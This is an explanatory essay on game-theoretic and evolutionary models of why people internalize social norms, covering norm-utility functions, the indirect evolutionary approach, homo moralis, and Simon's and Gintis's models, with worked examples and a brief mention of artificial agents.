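# Why norm internalization evolved: game-theoretic models and what they imply for artificial agents

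## What internalizing a norm means and why its evolution is a puzzle

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow. Some norms forbid theft or breaking promises, while others govern how close people stand to strangers. Groups may enforce norms with sanctions, which impose costs on people who break them or reward people who keep them. But sanctions leave much behaviour unexplained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, people routinely cooperate in cooperation games that they know are anonymous and played only once.

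One common explanation is norm internalization, in which people come to value following a norm for its own sake, apart from sanctions or other gains. But a person who values a norm in this way will sometimes give up resources that a less scrupulous neighbour keeps, and natural selection ordinarily favours the neighbour. Since about 1990, economists, biologists and anthropologists have built game-theoretic models to find out when selection could still produce such a disposition. These models do not depend on genes, so they apply to any population in which successful types leave more copies, including populations of artificial agents.

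### Four reasons to carry an empty bottle

A woman finishes a bottle of water in a street with no bin in sight. She can drop the bottle or carry it home. Carrying it is a nuisance to her and a small benefit to everyone who uses the street. The rule against littering is therefore an essential norm, the term *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) uses for a norm that eases a conflict between individual and collective interests. Conventions, such as driving on a particular side of the road, involve no such conflict, because each driver wants to do what the others do.

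Suppose she carries the bottle because she fears a fine or an angry stare. This is instrumental compliance, which means she follows the norm only when she expects a better material result from following it than from breaking it. The philosopher Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, describes a driver who loves speed but stays under the limit to avoid a ticket, and who accelerates wherever she knows there are no police. The woman would likewise drop her bottle on an empty street at night, because her motive for carrying it disappears with the incentive.

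She might instead carry it out of habit, putting it in her bag without thinking. Or she might be copying the people around her, in which case she will litter when they do. If she has internalized the norm, she carries the bottle both on the empty street and in a crowd that litters, and would feel bad about littering. She probably also minds when other people drop theirs. According to *How we learn social norms*, a three-stage account of norm learning, people who have internalized a norm follow it even when those around them do not, and react emotionally to violations. Just knowing a rule does not produce this behavior or these reactions. Kelly gives the example of a basketball fan who knows the whole rule book but never plays.

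Researchers draw these borders in different places. *How we learn social norms* includes a stored default option, which is close to habit, among the ways a person might internalize a norm. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021), a study of how a minority of internalizers affects cooperation, defines internalization as a tendency to follow the majority even when doing so lowers one's own fitness. The woman who litters when the crowd litters would count as having internalized a norm under that definition. The disagreement is partly about which kind of norm a person internalizes. A descriptive norm is what most members of the group do, and an injunctive norm is about what ought to be done. The two conflict when most people litter despite a norm that they shouldn't.

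Most of the models discussed here are about valuing the conduct itself. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, the economist Gintis (2003) describes norms enforced partly by internal sanctions such as shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem. In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (Gavrilets and Richerson, 2017), following an internalized norm is an end in itself, not merely a tool for reaching other goals or avoiding social sanctions. Someone who avoids guilt is still avoiding a sanction, but she can feel guilty without being caught and, importantly for evolution, guilt takes none of her resources.

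### Payoff, fitness and utility

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The models attach three different quantities to a result, and the subject is hard to follow unless they are kept separate.

Material payoff is what an agent gains or loses in resources, such as the effort of carrying the bottle or the amount of the fine. Fitness is the expected number of copies or descendants that a type leaves, and modellers usually assume it rises with material payoff. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how the agent values them, and the agent chooses the option with the highest utility. Utility and material payoff are the same for a purely self-interested agent, but they differ for an agent with an internalized norm, and selection acts on the payoff. In *How norms shape the evolution of prosocial behavior*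 (2024), for example, agents choose by utility but receive only the material payoff of their choice, so a clear conscience can influence what they choose without adding to what they receive.

To get from fitness to evolution, a model needs a rule for how the mix of types changes. The simplest one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out, is

share in the next generation = present share × own fitness ÷ average fitness.

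A type becomes more common when its fitness is above average and less common when its fitness is below average. When changes between generations are small, a differential equation called the replicator dynamics approximates this rule. The same equation describes cultural change if people imitate those who do well.

The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get a reward R each, and two defectors get a smaller amount P each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets the most, T, and the cooperator gets the least, S, so T > R > P > S. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Cooperators therefore have below-average fitness in every mixed population, and their share falls towards zero, even though everyone in a population of cooperators would get R, which is more than the P that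 defectors end up with.

A type is evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative cannot displace it once it is common. Under the biologist John Maynard Smith's definition, the common type must earn more against its own type than the newcomer earns against it. If the two earn the same, the common type must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself. This second condition rules out a newcomer that does equally well at first, gradually becomes more numerous, and then does better as its members meet each other more often. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma is stable by the first condition alone, because a defector earns more against a defector (P) than a cooperator does (S).

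### The norm-utility function

To put internalization into a game, modellers write a norm-utility function, a utility function that adds a value for following the norm to the material payoff. In its basic form it reads

U = (1 − η) × material payoff + η × v × x,

where x is 1 if the agent complies and 0 if it does not, v is the value that the norm attaches to compliance, and η (eta) is the internalization weight, the share of utility that depends on the norm. Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, use this function with one extra factor for social rank, and describe its two ends. An agent with η = 0 is "undersocialized" and cares only about its payoff. An agent with η = 1 is "oversocialized" and ignores its payoff altogether. Other models, among them *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (2025),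 have the same kind of weighting under different letters.

The function yields an exact condition for compliance. Let c be the net cost of complying, p the probability that others detect a violation, and s the sanction that follows detection. A complier has a material payoff of −c and a norm-breaker an expected payoff of −ps; whatever else the two receive is the same for both and drops out. The agent complies when

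(1 − η)(−c) + ηv > (1 − η)(−ps).

Moving the material terms to one side gives ηv > (1 − η)(c − ps), and solving for η gives

η > (c − ps) / (c − ps + v).

An agent's expected gain from breaking the norm is c − ps. If this is zero or negative, even an agent that has not internalized the norm complies out of self-interest, as with conventions and norms backed by reliable, heavy sanctions. The threshold matters only when c − ps is positive.

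If c = 1, p = 0.4, s = 1.5 and v = 1, the expected sanction is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. The gain from breaking the norm is then 0.4, and the threshold is 0.4 / 1.4, or about 0.286. Without the sanction, the gain is 1 and the threshold rises to 1 / 2 = 0.5. The following table gives the utilities for four agents.

| Weight η | Utility of complying | Utility of breaking, with sanction | Utility of breaking, no sanction | What the agent does |
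|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.60 | 0 | breaks the norm in both cases |
| 0.2 | −0.60 | −0.48 | 0 | breaks the norm in both cases |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.36 | 0 | complies only under the sanction |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.24 | 0 | complies in both cases |

The agent with a weight of 0.4 complies only because its conscience and the sanction work together, since neither would be enough alone. Only the last agent would carry the bottle down an empty street. Raising the detection probability to 0.6 lowers the threshold under the sanction to 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.09, so even a weak attachment to the norm is enough. Raising the cost of compliance to 3, with p back at 0.4, raises the threshold to about 0.71. This agrees with the remark in *Modelling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024) that people may disregard their personal norms when compliance is very costly.

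Older functions of this kind add a moral satisfaction to the payoff without reducing the payoff's weight, as in a model of restaurant tipping that Gavrilets and colleagues cite. The two forms predict the same choices as long as η is below 1, because dividing the condition above by (1 − η) gives ηv / (1 − η) > c − ps, where the left side is the moral satisfaction in units of payoff. At the threshold of η = 0.286, the left side is 0.4, exactly what the agent would gain by breaking the norm. It grows without limit as η approaches 1, so no finite material cost can make an oversocialized agent break the norm.

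The function is crude as psychology. On Kelly's account, an internalized norm acts on behaviour directly, bypassing deliberation, and a person often has to suppress it to break the rule. Comparing two utilities is a different process, so the function is best read as a summary of what people choose. Kelly also asks what it could mean, psychologically, to internalize a norm by degrees. Some models avoid that question by making internalization all-or-nothing. In *The whip and the Bible* (2021), which compares punishment with internalization, each person has some probability of being an "acolyte", who loses utility for failing to do a social duty. But a continuous weight is useful in evolutionary models because it can start near zero and change in small steps. Lozano and colleagues, for example, begin their simulations with weights between 0 and 0.05.

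### What selection does to the internalizer

Under the same assumptions about compliance and sanctions, a group might contain two types, an internalizer with η = 0.4 and a norm-breaker with η = 0. The internalizer loses 1 each round by complying, while the norm-breaker loses 0.6 on average to sanctions. Both walk through the same street, clean or dirty, so they benefit equally from other people's restraint. The internalizer is therefore 0.4 a round worse off, and the norm value v = 1 that it enjoys doesn't affect its fitness.

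Suppose everything else in life is worth 10 units to each type and fitness equals payoff. Internalizers then have a fitness of 9 and norm-breakers 9.4. If norm-breakers begin as 1 per cent of the group, they reach 99 per cent after about 211 generations under the replicator rule. If the growing litter lowers the 10 units for everybody, the takeover is faster, because the gap of 0.4 is then a larger fraction of the remaining fitness. Norm-breaking is therefore evolutionarily stable in this group, but internalization strong enough to change behaviour is not.

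Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, say more generally that selection among individuals always reduces reliance on norm psychology, their term for the evolved predisposition to follow norms. This needs one qualification, because an agent with a weight of 0.2 breaks the norm just as an agent with none does, and gets the same payoff. Selection within the group therefore removes weights above the threshold but does not affect those below it, unless the capacity to internalize itself reduces fitness. Gintis assumes that it does, because of the physiological and cognitive equipment it requires.

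The guilt people feel when they break a norm is a proximate explanation, which describes how the mechanism works. Solving the puzzle requires an ultimate explanation of how people came to have a mechanism that lowers their payoff by 0.4 a round. Sanctions reduce the advantage of breaking the norm, but in the example they don't eliminate it, and if they did, the agent would comply without internalizing anything. Punishing others also usually lowers the punisher's own payoff, so a model that relies on sanctions has to include an account of who imposes them.

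The calculation above depends on four assumptions, and each kind of answer in the literature gives up one of them. Gintis denies that an unsocialized agent correctly judges what serves its fitness, so acquiring norms can correct its aims. Other models let agents respond to a partner's known disposition. In *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, for example, it is rational to prefer partners who find sharing food rewarding in itself. In models with assortment, agents interact with their own type more often than they would by chance, so internalizers receive more than an average share of the benefits that other internalizers produce. Kido and Takezawa, like Gavrilets and Richerson before them, rely on multilevel selection, which acts among groups as well as among individuals within a group. A group with many internalizers can then outperform its rivals by more than its members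 lose to the norm-breakers among them.

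## The indirect evolutionary approach, 1987 to 2013

In the littering example, the norm-breaker gets a higher payoff partly because people treat her the same as the neighbour who carries her bottle home. If people could tell the two women apart, they might lend money to the careful one and ask the other to pay in advance. A conscience that lowers its owner's payoff by 0.4 a round when she carries her litter home could then raise it by more than that in her other dealings.

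The economist Robert Frank built a model on this possibility in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). His example is blushing. A blush can embarrass a liar by giving away the lie, but being known to blush is a great advantage in situations that require trust. Suppose a borrower promises to repay a loan, and no court will enforce the contract. Once she has the money, repaying is a pure loss to her. The lender knows this, so he doesn't lend. But if she would feel terrible about cheating him, and he can see that she would, she gets the loan. Frank models dealings like this, in which people gain by binding themselves to an action that will later look unattractive. The tastes that emerge from the model are very different from those in conventional rational-choice models.

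Economists had known since Thomas Schelling's work of 1960 that a player can gain by giving up options. Frank added that a feeling, such as guilt, can commit a player in the same way. For a borrower to gain from guilt, it must change what she does, and the lender must be able to detect it in advance. A borrower whose conscience is completely hidden repays her debts but gets no better terms than a cheat.

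### Solving the game, then counting the payoffs

In a 1992 chapter on reciprocal behaviour in simple games, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned this kind of reasoning into a general method that economists call the indirect evolutionary approach. Preferences guide choices, and the material payoffs of those choices determine which preferences spread.

The modeller first holds preferences fixed. For each pair of types that might meet, she writes down the game in terms of the two players' utilities and finds its Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where neither player can raise his own utility by changing his choice alone. She then calculates each type's material payoff, rather than its utility, in those equilibria, averages it over the partners the type meets, and puts the averages into the replicator rule or a similar rule.

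Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt place the indirect evolutionary approach between direct evolutionary models, which assume agents of "zero intelligence" who make no purposeful choices, and pure rational-choice models, which exclude selection. In the indirect approach, agents reason about what to do while selection acts on their preferences.

Take a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being the victim. A materialist cares only about these payoffs. An internalizer feels guilt worth 3 units when she defects against someone who cooperates, and otherwise values results as the materialist does. Guilt of this kind, which Akçay and Van Cleve later modelled in more detail, enters the utility function as a simple deduction:

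| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Materialist's utility from cooperating | 3 | 0 |
| Materialist's utility from defecting | 5 | 1 |
| Internalizer's utility from cooperating | 3 | 0 |
| Internalizer's utility from defecting | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

The materialist defects whatever his partner does. The internalizer prefers to cooperate with a cooperator (3 versus 2) and to defect against a defector (1 versus 0). Any guilt above 2 has this effect, because she would gain 2 by exploiting a cooperator. With less guilt, she behaves like a materialist.

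Suppose that each player can see the other's type. Two materialists defect and earn 1 each. An internalizer who meets a materialist knows that he will defect, so she defects too, and again both earn 1. When two internalizers meet, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and it pays them 3 each. If internalizers make up a share p of the population and pairs form at random, their average payoff is

3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p,

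while materialists earn 1 whatever p is. Internalizers therefore spread from any starting share and eventually take over.

This assumes that internalizers trust each other. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium between them, and if they settle on it they earn 1, like everyone else. Their advantage is also very small at the start. When they make up 1 per cent of the population it is 0.02 a round, and if fitness equals payoff they need about 55 generations to reach half the population.

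The content of the norm matters as much as its visibility. Suppose the internalizer felt guilt of 3 about every defection, including defection against a defector, as in the basic norm-utility function, which attaches the value v to compliance whatever others do. Defecting against a defector would then be worth 1 − 3 = −2 to her, so she would always cooperate. Materialists would earn 5 from each internalizer they met, for an average of 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p, while internalizers would average only 3p. Internalizers would therefore earn less at every value of p, even though everyone could see their type. In this game, visibility helps an internalizer only if she withholds cooperation from people who don't share her norm.

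Commitment can support retaliation as well as loan repayment. Guth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, studies people who answer harm with harm, even though retaliation comes too late to prevent the damage. He argues that mutants with an incentive to reciprocate have more reproductive success. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show that in almost every game, and for almost every way in which preferences might depart from payoffs, some amount of departure benefits the player. This result is strong evidence against pure self-interest but only weak support for norms, because spite and stubbornness also depart from payoffs, and a visible bad temper may be as good a commitment as a visible conscience.

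### The same agents with hidden preferences

Now suppose that the types look alike and players know only the share p. Materialists still defect. An internalizer who expects other internalizers to cooperate will meet a cooperator with probability p, so cooperating is worth 3p to her and defecting is worth 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p. She cooperates only if

3p ≥ 1 + p, that is, p ≥ 1/2.

If guilt is g instead of 3, the threshold is 1/(g − 1), so guilt of 5 lowers it to a quarter and guilt of 2.5 raises it to two thirds. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, a paper mainly about people who delegate choices to AI agents, Ao and Wu (2026) derive the same threshold for prisoner's dilemmas in general, using a bonus for mutual cooperation in place of guilt. They also note that universal defection remains an equilibrium at every p, so even a large majority of internalizers may fail to cooperate.

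Cooperating above the threshold doesn't help the internalizers last. They cooperate with everyone and earn 3p, while materialists earn 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is 1 + p more. If internalizers start at 80 per cent and fitness equals payoff, their share falls to 70, 56 and then 40 per cent over three generations. At 40 per cent they stop cooperating, so everyone earns 1 and selection between the types stops.

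The remaining internalizers would still feel guilt if they exploited a cooperator, but they no longer meet cooperators. Ao and Wu call such preferences dormant. An observer who recorded only behaviour would count everyone in the population as a materialist.

Around 2001 several economists proved that the example is typical. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, showed that plausible preferences that take account of other people's payoffs can destabilize a population of self-interested agents if people know each other's preferences. When preferences are hidden, self-interest is globally stable in a large set of environments, meaning the population moves towards it from any starting mix.

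Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached a matching conclusion about behaviour in the same year, showing that if preferences are hidden, any outcome that a stable mix of preferences supports must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. Eddie Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya confirmed this in 2007 with a model that allows a very wide range of preferences. They also showed that a symmetric equilibrium is stable if it is strict, meaning that anyone who departs from it alone does worse.

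These theorems hold because a rare newcomer with hidden preferences can't change how others treat her. Nobody can tell that she is there, so she faces a fixed pattern of behaviour, and the best she can do is take the action with the highest material payoff. A materialist does this by definition, so an agent with other preferences can match the materialist's payoff by taking the same action but can't exceed it.

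The only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so people who meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences cannot sustain cooperation. But the theorems restrict how people act, not what they feel, so the 40 per cent with dormant consciences can survive. The theorems also allow many internalized conventions, because following them does not lower a person's payoff.

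Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2019), in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, list the conditions under which self-interested people can resist invasion by people with any other preferences. The population must be very large and homogeneous, with clonal reproduction. People must not know each other's preferences but must have statistically correct beliefs about them, and all encounters must be equally likely. These conditions are sufficient and, except in knife-edge cases, necessary. A model in which costly internalization evolves must therefore relax at least one of them.

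### Mimicry and deception

Frank allows people some knowledge of each other's preferences, but someone who cares only about material payoffs might learn to fake the signs of a conscience, such as blushing. Larry Samuelson, introducing a journal symposium on the evolution of preferences in 2001, treated this possibility as a challenge to the whole indirect approach. He argued that a modeller can't just assume that others observe a preference, and that the model must explain the extent to which preferences become observable.

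The guilt example shows roughly how good the imitation must be. Suppose almost everyone is an internalizer, and a rare materialist passes for one with probability m. He earns 5 when he passes and 1 when his partner sees through him, for an average of 1 + 4m, while the internalizers around him earn 3. He does better than they do once m is above 1/2. If keeping up the act lowers his payoff by 1 each round, m must be above 3/4. So guilt need not be perfectly visible, but people must detect most impostors, and they must detect more of them when exploiting a cooperator brings a larger payoff. If that payoff were 9 instead of 5, and the act didn't lower it, a materialist would outearn internalizers by passing only a little over a quarter of the time.

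The signals of trustworthiness in Frank's model are imperfect, and Ao and Wu note that he recognized selfish people might imitate them. They also describe two later arguments. Arthur Robson and Samuelson argued in 2011 that the signals themselves evolve. Selfish people gain by copying a signal that earns trust, which makes the signal less informative, so a population may cycle endlessly through new signals and new mimics. Ed Hopkins proposed in 2014 that altruistic behaviour is itself the signal. The altruist gives something up to produce it but gains better partners.

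In *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019), Heller and Mohlin model preferences and the ability to deceive as evolving together. Each individual has a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication. Greater sophistication directly reduces fitness, but in some encounters it lets an individual deceive a less sophisticated opponent about her preferences and intentions. In the other encounters, the two observe each other's preferences. The main result is that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable, which counts against the stability of mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

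Deceivers can still undermine cooperation. An earlier version, Heller and Mohlin (2017), has a stricter condition for outcomes in which nobody randomizes. Such an outcome is stable, essentially, only if it is both efficient and a Nash equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has no such outcome, because mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium and mutual defection isn't efficient. In a population of cooperators, anyone who can deceive the others easily enough will get 5 while honest people get 3. The 2017 version also has other outcomes, in which people with different abilities to deceive coexist and play doesn't follow a Nash equilibrium.

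Guilt can therefore evolve as a commitment only if feeling it lowers fitness less than faking it does, or if faking it usually fails. The theory doesn't explain why either condition would hold.

### Homo moralis

In *Homo Moralis*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published in 2013, Alger and Weibull (2012) kept preferences hidden and instead dropped the assumption that people meet at random. People often deal with relatives, neighbours and former schoolmates, who may have got their values from the same source. This produces assortment, meaning that people with the same preferences meet more often than they would by chance, even when those preferences are rare and no one can tell what anyone else prefers.

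The model measures this assortment with an index σ (sigma). It is the probability that a carrier of a preference meets another carrier, minus the probability that a non-carrier meets one, in the limit where carriers are very rare. Non-carriers then almost never meet a carrier, so σ is just the chance that a rare type meets its own type. Random encounters have σ = 0, and σ = 1 if each type meets only itself. Alger and Weibull calculate the index for several simple cases:

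| Who interacts | Index σ |
|---|---|
| Full siblings who take their preferences from their parents | 1/2 |
| Half-siblings who do the same | 1/4 |
| Siblings, when a fraction d of couples divorce after the first child and have the next with someone else | 1/2 − d/4 |
| Full siblings who each copy a parent with probability r and otherwise a random adult | r²/2 |
| Business partners, when a fraction s of graduates team up with a schoolmate | s |
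| Two-man hunting teams, when a fraction m of young men leave their home community | 1 − m |

They then let selection choose among almost any preferences that a continuous utility function can represent. The one that emerges is

U(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x),

where π(x, y) is the material payoff to someone who plays x against a partner who plays y, and κ (kappa) is the degree of morality. The term π(x, x) is what she would earn if her partner did the same as she does. Alger and Weibull call an agent with this utility function *homo moralis*. With κ = 0 she is the self-interested *homo oeconomicus*. With κ = 1 she is *homo kantiensis*, after Kant's instruction to act only on a maxim that one could will as a universal law. Selection favours κ = σ.

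To see why, imagine a population that plays y and a few mutants that play x. A mutant meets a fellow mutant with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so her average payoff is

(1 − σ) π(x, y) + σ π(x, x).

This is the utility function of homo moralis with σ in the place of κ. If the residents have these preferences and play the action that maximizes them, no mutant can earn more by playing a different action. The residents only need to have inherited the right weight; they don't need to know σ or think about mutants.

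For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the utilities are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3(1 − κ) + 3κ = 3 | 0(1 − κ) + 3κ = 3κ |
| Defect | 5(1 − κ) + 1κ = 5 − 4κ | 1(1 − κ) + 1κ = 1 |

Against a defector, cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3κ ≥ 1, that is, when κ ≥ 1/3. Against a cooperator, the condition is 3 ≥ 5 − 4κ, which gives κ ≥ 1/2. Cooperation is therefore dominant when κ ≥ 1/2, although at κ = 1/2 the agent is indifferent if her partner cooperates.

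Alger and Weibull also allow players to randomize, and full cooperation then requires a higher κ. An agent who always defects against a cooperator gains 2, but if her partner did the same, each would lose 2, so the gain and the loss balance at κ = 1/2. If she defects only one time in a hundred, she gains 0.02, but if both did so, each would lose only about 0.01, because when one defects, the other is almost certainly cooperating. A small amount of cheating is therefore tempting until κ reaches 2/3. In equilibrium, an agent with κ = 1/2 cooperates two times in three, and one with κ of 1/4 or less never cooperates.

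Selection on payoffs leads to the same result when σ is 0.7, as it would be for hunting teams if three in ten young men moved away. In a population of defectors, everyone earns 1. Rare cooperators meet each other 70 per cent of the time and earn an average of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so they spread. In a population of cooperators, everyone earns 3. Rare defectors also meet each other 70 per cent of the time and earn an average of only 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2, so they die out.

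Like the theorems for random encounters, the formal theorem is about behaviour. A population with κ = σ resists every type that would act differently in its place, if its members always have a single best choice. A type that settles on some other action is open to invasion if the possible mutants include, for each available action, a type committed to it. Self-interest survives if σ is zero, or if one person's payoff doesn't depend on what the other does. Otherwise, even slight assortment generally leaves it open to invasion.

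How much morality this implies depends on σ, which the 2013 model takes as given. Alger and colleagues later derived σ by modelling a population of many small groups with limited migration between them. Limited migration makes members of a group more likely to share a recent ancestor, genetic or cultural, which produces assortment. But group members also compete with each other for resources and for places in the next generation, so an agent can gain by making her neighbours worse off. In terms of material payoff, the preferences that resist invasion generally combine self-interest, a Kantian concern, and a positive or negative weight on what neighbours get. This weight is negative (spite) when the risk of conflict between groups is low, and positive (altruism) when the risk is high. It is zero, leaving pure Homo moralis, only at a particular level of risk in between.

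Alger and colleagues find that cultural transmission may produce antisocial preferences, because people in the same group compete to have others adopt their ways. The Kantian concern fades as groups become very large or if all offspring migrate.

### A norm or a moral rule?

Homo moralis, like someone who has internalized a norm, gives up material payoff when no sanction threatens her. As Alger and Weibull describe her, she cares neither about what others think of her nor about what they actually receive, so her motive is not reputation or altruism in the usual sense.

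Homo moralis works out what to do from the payoffs, by considering what would happen if her partner did the same, rather than taking a rule from her group. A norm-utility function instead attaches a value to whatever conduct the norm prescribes, which could be honest dealing or a particular way of dressing. Homo moralis would never adopt a taboo on wholesome food, because everyone does worse if everyone observes it.

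Homo moralis and someone who has internalized a norm can also act differently when the norm is useful. Suppose two people earn 2 each if both use method A, 1 each if both use method B, and nothing if their methods differ. If the local norm is B, someone who has internalized it uses B. Homo moralis values B at 1 and A at 2κ, so if κ is above 1/2 she breaks the norm and uses A, even though others use B and she therefore earns nothing. If the two methods were equally good, like driving on the left or the right, an agent with κ = 1 would have no reason to prefer the one that others use.

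Ariel Rubinstein suggested another case to Alger and Weibull, in which following the general rule helps other people less than selfishness does. Two players who both choose A earn, say, 0.5 each, and two who both choose B earn nothing. If they choose differently, the one with A gets 2 and the one with B gets 1. In a country where everyone plays A, a selfish visitor plays B, because 1 is more than 0.5, and the local he meets gets 2. A visitor who is homo kantiensis (κ = 1) plays A 60 per cent of the time, because that is the best mixture if both players use it, and the local gets 1.1 on average. Alger and Weibull conclude that homo kantiensis is more moral only in the sense that she always acts on a principle independent of the situation and of who is acting.

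By these tests homo moralis follows a general moral rule, and she internalizes a norm only where it agrees with that rule. Selection could favour the general rule over an internalized norm, or the reverse, only across a variety of games, because in a single game both can lead to the same action. With hidden types and σ = 0.7, the earlier agent with guilt of 3 meets a fellow internalizer 70 per cent of the time even when her type is rare. This is above her threshold of one half, so she cooperates and earns 2.1, while the materialists around her earn about 1. Her narrow aversion to exploiting cooperators does as well here as the Kantian rule, which would also have her cooperate.

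Alger and Weibull consider people who take part in several kinds of interaction. They expect selection to produce a separate degree of morality for each kind, matched to its assortment, so the same person may be scrupulous with her family and quite selfish in a large anonymous market. This is more like having different norms for relatives and customers than applying one principle everywhere. But she inherits each degree of morality already fitted to its setting and learns no rule from the people around her.

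## Simon's docility and Gintis's internalization gene, 1990 to 2003

Frank's borrower and homo moralis both inherit preferences with fixed content. But children grow up valuing whatever conduct their society teaches, so they probably inherit a readiness to take on norms rather than the norms themselves. This readiness leaves a child open to lessons that lower her fitness, but it could still spread if most of what she learns is good for her.

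### A tax on docility

Herbert Simon, in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990), uses "docility" in the dictionary sense of being disposed to be taught. Docile people learn skills from others, along with what Simon calls proper behaviours, which are the goals, values and attitudes that win other people's support. Both kinds of learning raise fitness in a species whose young need years of care and whose adults can rarely get food or shelter without the consent of others.

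Nobody can check everything they are taught. Simon points out that many people believe less cholesterol would be good for them without having reviewed the medical evidence, and that most people avoid hot stoves without ever having touched one. Someone who investigated every lesson would lose much of the benefit of being taught. Along with the useful lessons, she can therefore accept some that lead her to help others to her own detriment. Simon describes this loss as a tax that society imposes on the gains from docility.

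His model measures everything in offspring. Let X be the number a person would have without any docility or altruism. A docile person gains d from what she learns and loses c through the altruism she learns along with it. Her altruism adds b offspring to the population, spread at random, so if docile people make up a share p, everyone receives bp on average. This gives

docile person: X + d − c + bp

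non-docile person: X + bp.

The difference is d − c, so docile people become more common whenever d > c. The help they give doesn't affect the comparison, because non-docile people receive just as much of it.

Suppose X = 2, d = 0.5, c = 0.25, b = 0.5 and p = 0.4. Docile people then have 2 + 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.2 = 2.45 offspring and the others have 2.2. If c were 0.6 instead, docile people would have 0.1 fewer offspring than the others, and docility would decline. With d = 0, they would have fewer offspring than the others at any positive c.

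Simon also asks how high the tax should be. He lets b rise with c, but with diminishing returns. For example, if b = √c, then for a given share p of docile people, the average fitness of the population is highest at c = 0.25, where a little more sacrifice adds as much to others as it takes from the altruist. But docile people multiply fastest at c = p²/4, which is 0.0025 when they make up a tenth of the population, 0.0625 when they make up half, and 0.25 only when everyone is docile. So a society can demand more altruism as docility spreads. Simon expects competition between societies to move the tax in this direction, because those that teach useful sacrifices grow faster than those that don't.

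A small loss of individual fitness can still produce a large benefit for society. Simon's example is voting. A single vote almost never changes the result of an election, so a self-interested person has little reason to vote, but a society that teaches voting as proper behaviour gets people to vote while reducing each voter's fitness only slightly.

Docility is broader than norm internalization. Simon's examples include people who behave well because they expect a blissful afterlife. Their compliance is instrumental, though it rests on a belief they can't check. Simon treats guilt and shame as further motives, possibly with a separate genetic basis.

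The argument also requires the lessons to be good on average, since otherwise d would not be positive. *Simon's Selection Theory*, a later review of his account, examines this as the critical assumption that social organizations know better than individuals.

### An allele for internalizing norms

Simon's d covers everything a person gains by learning from others. In Gintis's (2003) genetic model, the gain comes specifically from internalizing norms. The model describes gene-culture coevolution, in which inherited capacities and learned behaviour each alter the selection acting on the other.

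In the model, one gene with two versions, or alleles, controls the capacity to internalize. Everyone has two copies of the gene, one from each parent. Allele *a* permits internalization and is dominant, so one copy is enough. People with two copies of allele *b* cannot internalize anything. The capacity itself lowers fitness by a fraction u.

In Gintis's model, a norm C benefits whoever follows it. He has in mind norms like good hygiene, steady work habits and planning for the future. Internalizing C multiplies a person's fitness by 1 + t, while carrying the allele for internalization multiplies it by 1 − u. His simulations use t = 0.3 and u = 0.05, so a person with both the allele and the norm has a fitness of 1.3 × 0.95 = 1.235. A person with the allele but not the norm has a fitness of 0.95, and a person without the allele has a fitness of 1.

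Children with the allele can acquire the norm from their parents or from others in society. A child is equally likely to take after either parent, so if only one parent holds C, the child acquires it half the time. Older people outside the family and institutions such as rituals and schools then convert some of the children who did not acquire it from their parents. The chance of conversion is γ times the share of the population that holds the norm, though Gintis allows a different rate for children with one copy of *a*. A child with two copies of *b* never acquires the norm.

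A population in which nearly everyone has the allele and the norm appears to be stable, because people who lack the norm have fewer children and elders convert some of those children. One part of the mathematical test is inconclusive, so Gintis also ran extensive simulations and found no unstable case.

### Why rare internalizers die out

A population without internalizers is also stable unless the norm is extremely valuable. Suppose one woman in a large population of constant size has a single copy of *a* and holds norm C. The average couple has two children, and she has 1.235 times as many, or 2.47. Half of them, 1.235 on average, inherit her allele. Only half of those also acquire the norm, because her husband doesn't hold it. She leaves about 0.62 children with both the allele and the norm, so her type dies out.

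In general, a rare internalizer leaves ½(1 + t)(1 − u) successors. Under random mating, internalizers can invade only if

(1 + t)(1 − u) > 2.

With u = 0.05, t would have to be above 1.1, so the norm would have to more than double its holders' fitness. Teaching by elders makes no difference at this stage, because almost no elders hold the norm.

Gintis lists several ways around the problem besides a very large t. The allele could have some unrelated benefit that makes u negative. Children whose parents differ could also be more likely to adopt the norm than not. With t = 0.3 and u = 0.05, they would have to take after the internalizing parent at least 81 per cent of the time, since 0.81 × 1.235 is just above 1.

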